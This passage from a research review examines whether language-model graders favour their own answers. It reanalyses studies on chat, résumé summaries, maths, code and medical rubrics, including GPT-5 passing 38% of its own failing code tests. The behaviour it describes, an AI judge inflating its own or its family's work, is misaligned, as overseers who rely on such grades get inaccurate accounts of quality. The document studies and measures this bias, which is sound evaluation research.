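Here $H$ is the human rating, $a$ is the grader's general leniency, and $\beta$ is how closely its scores follow the human ones. The bracketed terms equal 1 when they apply and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ adjusts for the aspect of quality being rated. Self-preference is $\gamma$, the extra score a grader gives its own answer over another model's answer with the same human rating. If $\gamma$ is 0.25 and the grader gives another model's answer 0.40, it gives its own equally good answer 0.65.

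Nine models answered 596 prompts, and the same models graded all 5,364 answers. Three trained people rated each answer on six dimensions, such as helpfulness and logical correctness, and the study averaged their ratings. The prompts came from question-answering and summarisation datasets. The selection excluded highly subjective requests, such as requests for a joke, so the most open-ended tasks are missing.

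The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers. The effects were small, around 0.02 where average scores mostly ran from 0.90 to 1.0, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also differed by only about 0.02, so a bias of that size could decide which of them ranks higher.

Most models favoured themselves more on open questions than on summarisation. This fits the idea that self-preference grows with room for interpretation, since a grader can check a summary against its source. But the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed more self-preference on logical correctness than on the other dimensions, even though it is the dimension closest to having a right answer.

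Neither result is firm. Spiliopoulou and colleagues point out that the summarisation datasets are older, so the models may have learned from training on them to prefer other writers' summaries. Correctness was rated on a three-point scale, so one step covered half the range, compared with a quarter on the five-point dimensions.

Noise in the human ratings can also produce false self-preference. Suppose an unbiased grader's answers really are 0.10 better than the others'. With perfect ratings, $\beta$ is 1 and the regression attributes the whole difference to quality. If noise halves $\beta$, the regression attributes only 0.05 to quality, and the remaining 0.05 appears as self-preference. By the same arithmetic, a weak model would seem to underrate itself. This pattern fits the results for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B, but not those for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is much weaker than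 GPT-4o and still favoured itself.

This error would make strong models look more biased wherever human ratings are noisier. It is unclear whether ratings of correctness or helpfulness are the better guide to quality, because two measures of agreement rank them in opposite order. All three raters agreed on 90% of answers for correctness and 68% for helpfulness, but most answers were correct, so raters would often have agreed on correctness by chance. A measure that allows for chance gives 0.31 for correctness and 0.47 for helpfulness, where 1 is perfect agreement.

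### Pairs of answers that seem equally good

If two answers are equally good, a grader has no reason to keep choosing its own. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to measure self-preference without human labels. Twenty models answered 100 AlpacaEval prompts. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the study treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. Each of the twenty models then compared its own answers with equal ones from other models. A choice counted only if the grader made it with the answers shown in both orders.

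The study subtracts a baseline from the rate at which the grader picks itself. To get it, the grader compares pairs of equally good answers by other models, and the baseline is how often it picks a pre-designated one of the two in both orders. These are the results for five of the graders:

| Grader | Picks its own answer | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
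| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 points |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

Self-preference differed greatly even between two versions of DeepSeek-V3. Thirteen of the twenty graders passed a basic test, choosing the better of two clearly unequal answers at least 80% of the time, but passing did not ensure impartiality. Of the thirteen, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four favoured others by more than 8 points, and three fell in between.

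Yang, Hu and colleagues argue that the subtraction also removes general tastes, such as a preference for long answers, but their formula doesn't do this. It counts every pair of other models' answers twice, with each answer as the designated one once. The baseline is therefore always half the share of pairs on which the grader gives a consistent verdict, whatever its taste. A grader that prefers bullet points and always writes them would rate its own answers above every prose answer, while its baseline could never exceed 50%. So the subtraction corrects for inconsistent verdicts, but it can't separate a grader's preference for its own work from its preference for a style.

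The method also assumes that the paired answers are equal in quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by more than 0.25 points on about half of the answers, so many "equal" pairs could contain a real difference. Three human experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of similar quality, and their groupings matched the automatic labels for 79.8% of pairs, which is good for a sample that deliberately favoured close cases. But if the two scoring models underrate a grader's style, that grader's answers will be paired with worse ones, and the grader will be right to choose its own. Such mismatches could be more common in creative writing, where taste matters more, than in explanations.

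The results by task don't settle the question. Ten models significantly favoured themselves on text generation, eight on providing information and seven on explanation. The average strength of self-preference was 0.17, 0.21 and 0.25 respectively, so it rose as the number of models fell, but each average includes only the models that favoured themselves. The paper's two sets of figures also conflict. For example, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scores 0.86 on text generation in one and 0.336 in the other. All three categories are open-ended, and only three of the 100 prompts asked for code.

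To reduce self-preference, the grader can pick the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, with the majority deciding the verdict. The idea is that a familiar style has less influence when the grader has to judge a specific quality such as accuracy. In four models that favoured themselves, this method reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average without noticeably weakening their ability to spot clearly better answers. The reduction was 69.9% for LongCat-Flash-Chat but averaged under 20% for the other three. Asking for an explanation before the verdict sometimes made self-preference slightly worse.

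### Same content, different writers

Another approach is to keep the facts the same and change only the writer. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) did this in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, using 2,245 résumés written before language models were in wide use. They removed the short summary at the top of each résumé and had models write a new one from the rest. A grader then saw two summaries for the same person, one it had written and one written by the applicant or another model, and chose the stronger candidate.

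With controls for length, tone and other features of the text, the larger models' self-preference against human writing ranged from 67% to 82%. (The range was 68% to 88% in an earlier abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?*) Each percentage is the difference between two rates, so GPT-4o's 82% means it would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and the applicant's about 9%. In simulated hiring rounds, applicants were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted if the grader had written their summaries.

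The content isn't quite fixed, however. In one example from the paper, the applicant's summary mentions a friendly attitude and skill with network problems, while GPT-4o's lists a degree, two languages and experience as a teacher and nursing aide. The grader saw only the summaries, so it had good reason to choose GPT-4o's. In a fairer version of the experiment, the models polished the applicant's own summary without changing the qualifications. Self-preference was weaker, but most models still favoured their own versions.

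Much of the effect may also be a general preference for machine-written prose. In direct comparisons, before any controls, GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own by 39 percentage points, so it probably isn't rejecting human summaries just because it didn't write them.

Xu and colleagues also tried two remedies. Telling the grader to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text cut Llama-3.3-70B's self-preference from 79% to 30%, but GPT-4o's only from 82% to 61%. Adding the votes of two small Llama models cut GPT-4o's self-preference to 30%. Because those small models had little preference either way, some of the drop may come from adding noise to the verdict.

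The reverse test is to make the style the same while leaving the content alone. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' AlpacaEval answers in one "attractive" style. The self-preference score of the base model Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and that of its 70B counterpart fell from 3.3 to 1.4. Wording could therefore account for more than half of the measured self-preference. But a strong rewriter may also have improved the weaker answers, which would lower the small model's score even if it picked answers at random.

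Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in wording by having ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, repeatedly choose 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 sentences. All ten then graded the 300 selections without knowing which model had made each one. The selections still differed enough between models for a simple program to identify the source 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

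Seven of the ten graders gave their own selections higher average scores, but this mostly reflected quality. Kimi K2.6 rated its own 1.09 points higher on a seven-point scale, and nearly all the other graders also ranked Kimi's among the best. After adjusting for selection quality and each grader's strictness, and dropping two graders that gave almost everything the same marks, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.003 points. With those two included it was 0.18, although a version that let self-preference vary by grader again found no significant effect. (Telling a grader that a selection was its own did raise the score, whoever had made it.)

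Choosing ingredients for a story is extremely open-ended, so these results are good evidence that openness alone doesn't produce self-preference. They fit the view that much of it comes from wording. But experiments that vary only the wording would miss an important cause of self-preference on verifiable tasks, where a grader can repeat the mistake that led to its own wrong answer. Using such experiments to compare the two kinds of task would understate self-preference in maths.

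### Findings that survive a change of reference

Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human ratings with reference scores from one model family at a time, removing that family's models from the graders and writers. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favoured themselves, and Llama 3 8B still underrated itself. That makes noise in the human ratings a less likely explanation, though models and people could overlook the same things.

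Awuni and colleagues added human verdicts to an analysis based on models. On 248 comparisons where two people had agreed on a verdict, a grader's odds of supporting a related model's answer were about 1.45 times its odds of supporting an unrelated model's. Adjusting for the human verdicts left that figure almost unchanged. But the two people had agreed on only two-thirds of the items they labelled, so their verdicts are a rough measure of quality, and adjusting for them may have missed some real differences in quality.

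The amount of self-preference assigned to each model is less stable. Because DeepSeek-V3 did the rewriting in the style experiment, Chen, Wang and colleagues dropped it from the panel there. Even before any rewriting, this raised Llama-3.1-70B's score from 0.4 to 3.3 points and lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 21.6 to 18.7. Both pairs of scores add up to 22.0, for a simple reason. Suppose model A gives itself a share $x$ of the wins, model B gives itself $y$, and the panel gives A a share $g$. Their self-preference scores then add up to

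$$(x - g) + \bigl(y - (1 - g)\bigr) = x + y - 1.$$

When the two graders' self-preference scores are added together, the panel's verdict cancels out. The total measures how far the graders disagree in their own favour, whichever panel is used. The choice of panel affects only how that total is divided between them, so it can determine which model looks biased.

Xu and colleagues asked people to judge some of the summaries without knowing who had written them, and these judgments supported only part of the résumé results. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B still tended to choose their own summaries over the applicants', even where people preferred the applicants'. But the preference for their own summaries over other models' was no longer statistically significant for any of the three. Llama's estimated self-preference against GPT-4o was 13%, with a 95% confidence interval from −22% to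 47%, so the human sample was too small to rule out even a large self-preference.

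## Separating self-preference from weak grading

A grader that picks its own wrong answer may be guessing. It couldn't solve the problem, so perhaps it can't tell a right solution from a wrong one either, and it will pick its own answer about half the time by guessing. This objection applies especially to the harmful propensity in the maths experiments, which is measured only on questions that the grader got wrong, and those are probably the ones it grades worst.

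*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) found a strong link between a model's ability to answer a question and its ability to grade answers to it. A grader could agree well with people overall and still grade poorly on the questions it couldn't answer. Giving the grader a correct reference answer written by a person helped a lot. With these references, the small Qwen2.5-7B agreed with people more closely than GPT-4o did with machine-written references. *Variation in Verification* found that the link between solving and grading varies with difficulty. It was clearest on problems of medium difficulty, while on easy problems better solvers were hardly better graders.

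### Swapping the author

Roytburg and colleagues test the objection by changing the author of the wrong answer while keeping the grader, the question and the right answer the same. Their control, the Evaluator Quality Baseline, has four steps:

1. Take a question that the grader got wrong and an opponent got right.
2. Show the grader both answers, in both orders, and record the average probability of a vote for its own wrong answer.
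3. Replace that answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and record the probability of a vote for the substitute.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first.

Let $L$ be the set of questions that the grader got wrong and the opponent got right. For a question $x$, let $p(x, \text{own})$ be the probability that the grader votes for its own wrong answer, and $p(x, k)$ the probability that it votes for the wrong answer of model $k$. If $K_x$ is the set of other models that also got $x$ wrong, then

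$$\text{remainder} = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{x \in L}\left[\,p(x,\text{own}) - \frac{1}{|K_x|}\sum_{k \in K_x} p(x,k)\right].$$

Suppose the right answer to a maths problem is 12, the opponent answered 12 and the grader answered 15. The grader votes for its own answer with a probability of 60% when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, an average of 55%. It votes for one substitute, which answered 18, with a probability of 40%, and for another, which also answered 15, with a probability of 50%. The substitutes average 45%, which leaves a remainder of 10 percentage points. A grader that tossed a coin would average 50% in both conditions, so its remainder would be zero.

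The remainder is the gap defined at the start of this report, applied to votes between two answers. It is the rate at which a grader backs its own wrong answers minus the rate at which it backs other models' wrong answers. The second rate still matters to anyone relying on the grades, because a grader that backs 45% of other models' wrong answers is a bad grader of its own work too, even if it doesn't favour itself.

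### What was left on each task

Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to the maths, code and exam questions from Chen, Wei and colleagues, and to the AlpacaEval, translation and TruthfulQA experiments by Chen, Wang and colleagues. They also applied it to QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test with an answer key, and to the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used. On tasks without an answer key, the "wrong" answer is the one the reference verdict treats as worse.

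| Task | Graders | Wrong answers per grader | Average remainder | Significant remainders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 11 | 20–144 | 2.0 points | 2 |
| MBPP+ (code) | 11 | 45–147 | 4.4 points | 7 |
| MMLU | 11 | 50–210 | 6.9 points | 7 |
| QuALITY | 3 | 2,146–2,341 | −2.5 points | 1 |
| Translation | 3 | 147–690 | 4.8 points | 3 |
| AlpacaEval | 8 | 324–2,261 | 6.6 points | 5 |
| TruthfulQA | 3 | 283–559 | 11.0 points | 3 |
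| News summaries | 4 | 59–173 | −20.7 points | 0 |

For news summaries, the four "graders" are GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on two datasets each. These averages come from the paper's main results table, which sometimes differs from its text. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference on AlpacaEval is 49% before the correction and 3.2% after it in the text, but 39.1% and 6.8% in the table.

The control removed most of the measured self-preference on every task. The average reduction was 99% on MATH500 and 68% on TruthfulQA, with translation and AlpacaEval in between. Apart from MMLU, the reduction shrank as tasks became more open-ended. MMLU's average reduction was 93%, but this was raised by a 167% reduction for Llama-3.2-3B, which chose other models' wrong answers more often than its own. In points, slightly more self-preference remained on MMLU than on AlpacaEval, and the largest remainder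 for any grader on any task was 23.3 points, for Llama-3.3-70B on MMLU.

So having an answer key doesn't prevent self-preference, at least where checking an answer is about as hard as giving it.

News summaries are an exception in the other direction. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo chose their own summary over a better one 47% to 50% of the time, but chose a substitute's summary over a better one 67% to 70% of the time. This isn't self-preference, and it doesn't look like guessing either. The substitutes may have written better summaries, since those used for GPT-4 were Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, all much newer than GPT-4.

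The control also changes which models look biased. On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B chose its own answer 49.8% of the time when it was the worse one and had a remainder of −0.2 points, which is consistent with choosing at random. Qwen2.5-32B did so only 22.3% of the time but had a remainder of 11.9 points. The small models' high scores in the original experiment therefore mostly reflected weak grading. On MMLU, the remainder rose with each increase in Qwen model size, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion. This supports the earlier finding that larger Qwen models are more likely to choose their own wrong answers, although the corrected figures are much smaller.

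### What 51% and 89.6% refer to

Roytburg and colleagues report that only 51% of earlier findings remained statistically significant. They seem to count each pairing of a grader and a task as one finding, since 28 of the 54 results behind the table above, or 52%, are significant. Counted this way, self-preference remained significant in 17 of 36 cases on tasks with an answer key and 11 of 14 on AlpacaEval, translation and TruthfulQA, but in none of the four news cases. Sample size explains part of the difference, because a small remaining effect is easier to detect in 2,000 answers than in 50.

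The paper's other headline figure, 89.6%, has changed meaning between versions. The January 2026 abstract gives it as the amount by which the correction could reduce measurement error. The abstract for the International Conference on Machine Learning describes the surviving 51% of examples as "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass", which could suggest that nearly all self-preference survived. The plain-language summary on the same page gives it as the share of reported cases that show no true self-preference, which is hard to reconcile with half of the cases remaining significant.

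The figure is most likely the average fall in measured self-preference. Averaging the 50 results outside news summaries gives 89.5%. The average can be this high even if much of the measured self-preference remains in some graders, because in others it fell by more than 100%.

### Three graders on the same six tasks

Each task's average covers a different set of graders. Several tiny Qwen models lower the AlpacaEval average, and several large ones raise the maths average. Three graders took part in all six main tasks, so their results make a fairer comparison. Each cell gives the percentage of votes for the grader's own wrong answers, followed by the points that remained after the swap.

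| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 49.7 → 9.4 | 32.9 → −4.7 | 40.8 → −1.6 |
| MBPP+ | 45.0 → 6.6 | 29.6 → 1.0 | 22.9 → 0.0 |
| MMLU | 52.8 → 10.3 | 35.5 → 0.3 | 33.9 → −5.9 |
| Translation | 31.0 → 3.1 | 42.4 → 3.2 | 23.3 → 8.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 37.6 → 4.9 | 39.1 → 6.8 | 43.5 → 22.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 38.4 → 11.7 | 37.6 → 9.1 | 28.9 → 12.3 |

Gemma's average remainder is −2.5 points on the three tasks with a key and 14.4 on the three without. Llama's averages are −1.1 and 6.4. For both models, every remainder on a task without a key is higher than every remainder on a task with one. Qwen's average is slightly higher on tasks with a key, at 8.8 points compared with 6.6 on the rest. Dividing the two rates instead of subtracting them gives the same pattern for Gemma and Llama, but Qwen's average ratio is about 1.2 on both kinds of task.

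TruthfulQA is hard to classify as verifiable or open-ended. Most of its questions have a right answer, and the prompt asks which response is more truthful. But the responses are free text, and a panel of models judged which one was worse. If TruthfulQA is counted as verifiable, Gemma and Llama still keep more self-preference on open-ended tasks than on verifiable ones (15.5 points against 1.2 for Gemma, and 5.0 against 1.4 for Llama). Qwen moves further in the opposite direction, with 4.0 points on open-ended tasks and 9.5 on verifiable ones.

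However, Qwen's results on tasks with an answer key are fragile. It had only 29 wrong answers on MATH500, and the reported p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −2 to 21 points. On QuALITY, where it had 2,259 wrong answers, its remainder was −6.5 points. Its average remainder across MATH500, MBPP+ and MMLU is 0.5 points in an appendix table, but the main table implies 8.8. Qwen's results are therefore weak evidence against a difference between the two kinds of task. The small maths sample matters less for Gemma, because its interval, calculated the same way, is about −6 to 3 points, far below its 23-point remainder on AlpacaEval.

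### Are the substitutes equally bad?

The control works only if the substitute's wrong answer is about as convincing as the grader's own. Roytburg and colleagues match answers by correctness, which they acknowledge doesn't guarantee equal quality. They find that graders' win rates correlate strongly with their substitutes' (0.85), which shows that the matching works reasonably well on average.

A weaker substitute would inflate the remainder, because weaker models make errors that are easier to spot. This is a particular problem for the largest graders, which have few equals to supply substitutes. The appendix includes two stricter versions of the control. One uses only substitutes that gave the same wrong final answer as the grader, and the other uses only the two models closest to it in accuracy. These are the average remainders on MATH500, MBPP+ and MMLU for six of the eleven graders,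 in points:

| Grader | All substitutes | Same wrong answer | Two closest in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.8 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 11.6 | 11.8 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.4 | 13.5 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5 | −5.4 | −3.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.6 | −1.9 | −3.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −9.6 | −9.1 | −4.6 |

The three large graders had a positive remainder in every version, but closer matching on accuracy reduced it for all of them, so some of their apparent self-preference probably came from being shown clumsier wrong answers. In the middle column, the grader and the substitute reached the same wrong answer, so a shared mistake can't explain why the grader preferred its own version. Something in the reasoning or wording must have made a difference.

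Matching answers is harder on open-ended tasks because one losing chat answer can be much worse than another, whereas wrong answers to a maths problem are equally wrong. If a grader's own losing answers are better than the substitutes, the grader can favour its own more often for that reason, and the difference is wrongly counted as self-preference.

Some of Gemma's 22.9 points on AlpacaEval may come from this. Gemma had only 324 losing answers there across two opponents, while Llama-3.1-8B had 2,038 across four. Gemma was therefore probably the stronger writer, and stronger writers tend to lose by less. The data don't show how much of the 22.9 points this explains, but it weakens the clearest example of self-preference on an open-ended task.

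If a grader also favours models from its own family, using those models as substitutes would hide some of its self-preference. Leaving them out changed the results very little.

### Labels and independent trials

A three-model panel, the same one Chen, Wang and colleagues used, decided which answer was worse on AlpacaEval, translation and TruthfulQA. Agreement between any two of its members was 0.60 to 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The panel's random mistakes largely cancel out because they affect the grader's answers and the substitutes' answers alike, but a bias against the grader's style does not cancel out.

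Suppose that, of the answers the panel marks as worse, 30% of the grader's own and 10% of the substitutes' are really better. Suppose also that the grader backs answers that are really better 80% of the time and answers that are really worse 30% of the time. It will then back its own marked-down answers 45% of the time and the substitutes' 35% of the time, leaving a 10-point remainder even though it has no self-preference. These numbers are invented, but they are enough to produce most of the open-ended remainders in the table. Panel errors can't affect tasks with an answer key, so they could create the difference found for Gemma and Llama.

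Another difference is that the graders could declare a tie on MATH500, MBPP+ and MMLU, but had to choose an answer on the three open-ended tasks. Frequent ties would leave less probability for either answer, which would shrink the remainder. This is probably a minor problem, because the uncorrected rates were about as high on the tasks that allowed ties as on those that didn't.

The p-values also call for caution, because such values can easily be too small. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which five models chose between human-written and machine-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. It tests whether each model preferred its own descriptions by more than one would expect from their general appeal and the model's general liking for machine-written text. This preference was highly significant when the 21,828 choices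 were treated as independent. But results for different pairings of writer and grader varied about four times as much as independent choices would. A test that accounted for this variation found a preference of 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, which includes zero.

Roytburg and colleagues' results also vary a lot between pairings. On MATH500, Gemma-2-27B had a remainder of 23.6 points against Gemma-2-2B and −36.1 against Mistral-7B, while the overall remainder was 1.4 points. A p-value that treats every wrong answer as independent evidence doesn't account for how other opponents could have changed the average, so a "significant" result is weaker evidence here than usual.

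### Two other studies under the same objection

In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) tested four models on revisions that a program could check. Their result agrees with the small average remainders on MATH500 and code. But, as Żatuchin points out, the study couldn't rule out effects below 13 points. On tasks with an answer key, 32 of the 36 remainders that Roytburg and colleagues found are below that, so the two studies could easily agree even if self-preference of that size is real.

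The medical study by Ansari and colleagues is the best evidence that self-preference on an open-ended task can be more than weak grading. It compares the ranks each model gave its own answers with the ranks other models gave them, without a swap. As a result, guessing can look like self-preference when a model's answers rank low. A model that ranks eight answers at random places its own at 4.5 on average. The two Qwen models' answers ranked lowest, averaging 6.5 and 7.0, so a Qwen grader that guessed would appear to favour itself by at least two places.

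Guessing has the opposite effect at the top of the table. If the other models rank a model's answers better than 4.5, that model would tend to rank its own answers lower than the others do if it guessed, and so would appear to underrate them. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, so weak grading can't be the whole explanation, though a preference for a familiar style could be.

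A few weak graders can also distort an average. In the story-ingredient study by Chae and colleagues, the graders showed self-preference on average only when Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 were included. For every quality they rated, these two models put at least 81% of their marks on two adjacent scores.

### How uncertain the votes were

If graders are guessing, their votes should be uncertain. Roytburg and colleagues measured this with entropy, which for a vote with probability $p$ is

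$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Entropy is 1 when the grader is evenly split, 0.47 when it is split 90% to 10%, and 0 when it is certain. On questions the graders had got wrong, those with higher average entropy when judging their own wrong answers also tended to have higher average entropy when judging the substitutes' (a correlation of 0.85). Roytburg and colleagues take this as further evidence that uncertainty, rather than narcissism, explains most of the votes.

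The finding supports the premise of the objection, but it can't rule out self-preference, because opposite leanings of equal strength have the same entropy. A grader that backs its own wrong answer with a probability of 70% and a substitute's with a probability of 30% has an entropy of 0.88 bits in both cases, even though it favours itself by 40 points. The subtraction would detect that difference.

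A second analysis compared questions the graders got wrong with those they got right. In 41 of 56 experiments, the votes were more uncertain on the questions they got wrong, and the average difference across all 56 was 0.11. But this difference was only weakly correlated with self-preference (0.25). If guessing explained nearly all of the self-preference, the correlation would probably be stronger.

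TruthfulQA had the largest difference in entropy, at 0.25, and the largest average remainder. With only three graders, this may be a coincidence. Another possible explanation is that a grader that can't identify the true answer chooses the one that sounds more like its own writing.

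## Objective and subjective rubrics compared

Roytburg and colleagues compared maths and code with chat by combining experiments from several teams, which had used different graders and prompts. Pombal, Rei and Martins instead had the same twelve graders mark both kinds of task, one rubric criterion at a time. The graders were three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, two of Meta's Llama 4 models (Scout and Maverick), three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, OpenAI's GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120B, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet. These models also wrote the answers, and each graded all twelve models' answers, including its own.

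Two of the three benchmarks have objective criteria. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as writing a sentence in lower case. LiveCodeBench supplied 177 programming problems, with each unit test as a criterion. HealthBench has subjective criteria, which doctors wrote for its medical conversations.

### Twelve graders on three benchmarks

The self-to-others ratio is a grader's overestimation rate on its own failures divided by its average overestimation rate on the failures of models from other families. For a negative criterion, such as being too wordy, overestimation means marking the fault as absent when the answer has it.

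For example, GPT-5's own programs failed 337 tests, and GPT-5 marked 128 of these (38.0%) as passed. For programs from other model families, its average rate was 1.9%. The ratio of the unrounded rates is 20.15.

Each cell in the table gives the percentage of the grader's own failures that it passed, then the percentage of other families' failures that it passed, then the ratio of the two.

| Grader | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
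|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 98.6 / 95.8 (1.03) | 13.9 / 9.0 (1.54) | 56.1 / 48.4 (1.16) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 88.1 / 85.5 (1.03) | 59.7 / 61.5 (0.97) | 39.7 / 38.7 (1.03) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 94.9 / 87.6 (1.08) | 52.3 / 50.9 (1.03) | 38.0 / 34.5 (1.10) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 70.9 / 67.7 (1.05) | 79.2 / 67.8 (1.17) | 25.0 / 31.1 (0.80) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.1 / 70.6 (1.12) | 77.8 / 57.9 (1.34) | 17.0 / 24.1 (0.71) |
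| Qwen3 4B | 73.9 / 69.7 (1.06) | 28.8 / 13.0 (2.21) | 42.4 / 44.0 (0.96) |
| Qwen3 30B | 83.3 / 79.7 (1.05) | 30.4 / 28.1 (1.08) | 41.6 / 39.4 (1.06) |
| Qwen3 235B | 80.0 / 61.7 (1.30) | 6.3 / 7.6 (0.83) | 10.2 / 9.1 (1.12) |
| gpt-oss-120B | 24.1 / 18.5 (1.30) | 19.9 / 3.3 (5.97) | 8.4 / 8.4 (1.00) |
| GPT-5 | 21.9 / 14.9 (1.47) | 38.0 / 1.9 (20.15) | 8.3 / 5.4 (1.54) |
| Claude Haiku | 45.8 / 39.8 (1.15) | 38.0 / 22.3 (1.71) | 11.2 / 12.5 (0.90) |
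| Claude Sonnet | 35.9 / 36.6 (0.98) | 29.7 / 16.6 (1.78) | 3.1 / 3.3 (0.93) |

Nine of the twelve graders have a higher ratio on code than on HealthBench. The difference between the two rates follows the same pattern, averaging 11.2 points on code, 5.7 on IFEval and 0.2 on HealthBench. Leaving out the two OpenAI models lowers the code average to 8.1 points and hardly changes the other two. Llama 4 Maverick has the second-largest gap between code and HealthBench, after GPT-5. It passed its own failures 20 points more often than other models' failures on code, but 7 points less often on HealthBench.

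This is the reverse of what one would expect if self-preference grew with room for interpretation.

The IFEval figures are less certain because the stronger models failed few criteria. GPT-5's answers failed only 32, and as grader it marked 7 of those as passed, so the 95% interval for its ratio is 0.48 to 2.53. Pombal and colleagues also compared whole answers, counting a mistake whenever a grader scored the worse of two answers as equal or better. GPT-5 made that mistake 1.66 times as often when the worse answer was its own, with an interval of 1.10 to 2.35.

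### GPT-5's ratio of 20

The ratio is so high partly because GPT-5 almost never passes another family's broken program. If it had passed 5% of them instead of 1.9%, its ratio would have been under 8. But a small denominator can't explain the 38%, and GPT-5's 36-point gap is also the largest in the table.

The reported interval for the ratio, 16.6 to 24.6, is probably too narrow. Pombal and colleagues calculated it by resampling individual tests, which treats them as independent. But each problem has about 33 tests, and a broken program can fail most of them at once, so GPT-5's 337 failures could come from just over ten programs.

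GPT-5's mistakes may also be unusually hard to spot. To check this, Pombal and colleagues sorted the programs by how accurately all twelve graders had marked them. Programs that the graders marked correctly less than 70% of the time contained 65% of GPT-5's failed tests, but only 19% of Gemma 3 4B's. Among programs of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio was 13.7, 14.7 and 7.4 in three bands, and zero in an easier one. The ratio for gpt-oss-120B fell from 5.97 to 1.1 and 2.0 in the two hardest of these bands, where the intervals include 1.

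A stricter check uses only tests that both GPT-5 and one other model failed. GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to pass its own program as Claude Sonnet's, 7.1 times as likely as gpt-oss-120B's and 12.3 times as likely as Qwen3 235B's. The same check on HealthBench gave ratios between 1.3 and 1.5. This check doesn't remove the problem entirely, because when two programs fail the same test, the fault can still be harder to spot in one of them.

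A majority vote of five graders, one from each family, passed GPT-5's failures 4.2 times as often as it passed other families' failures, even though GPT-5 had only one of the five votes. So a good part of the 20 probably reflects errors that are hard for all graders to catch.

GPT-5's relative, gpt-oss-120B, was nearly as lenient as GPT-5. The published family ratios imply that gpt-oss-120B passed about 30% of GPT-5's failed tests and 20% of its own, while GPT-5 passed about 22% of gpt-oss-120B's. After adjusting for each grader's leniency and how hard each model's errors are to detect, a model grading its own code instead of its relative's adds only about 3 points. The 20 points therefore mostly reflect both OpenAI models missing faults in OpenAI models' code, and have little to do with GPT-5 favouring itself in particular.

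### The vote behind the HealthBench figures

On IFEval and LiveCodeBench, a program decides which criteria an answer fails. On HealthBench, a majority vote of five models decides, and the five include one from every grader's family. This hides some self-preference. For example, if the other four models split evenly over whether GPT-5's answer meets a criterion, GPT-5 has the deciding vote. If it passes its own answer, the criterion counts as met, and its judgment is not recorded as a mistake.

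Pombal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, excluding each grader's own model family from the vote. The ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26 for gpt-oss-120B and from 1.54 to 1.67 for GPT-5, while the other ten graders' ratios changed by at most 0.02. So including same-family votes had hidden some self-preference in the OpenAI models, but it can't explain the difference between code and HealthBench.

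Removing relatives from the vote doesn't remove the vote's errors. On HealthBench's test of graders, which relies on doctors' verdicts, the largest model in each family scored only 0.61 to 0.68, where 1 is perfect. Even a few errors can shrink the ratio a lot while barely changing the gap. Suppose that 5% of the criteria marked as failed were really met, and that GPT-5 rightly passed 80% of those, whoever wrote the answer. That would add 4 points to both of its rates. Without those points, its rates would be about 4.5% and 1.5%, and its ratio would be 3.1 instead of 1.5, but the gap would stay at about 3 points.

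Some of the self-preference on HealthBench also depends on which models the grader is compared with. When Pombal and colleagues compared each grader only with models whose answers were of similar quality, three graders had ratios clearly above 1: GPT-5 (1.38), Gemma 3 4B (1.35) and Claude Haiku (1.13). The other nine had ratios between 0.71 and 1.05.

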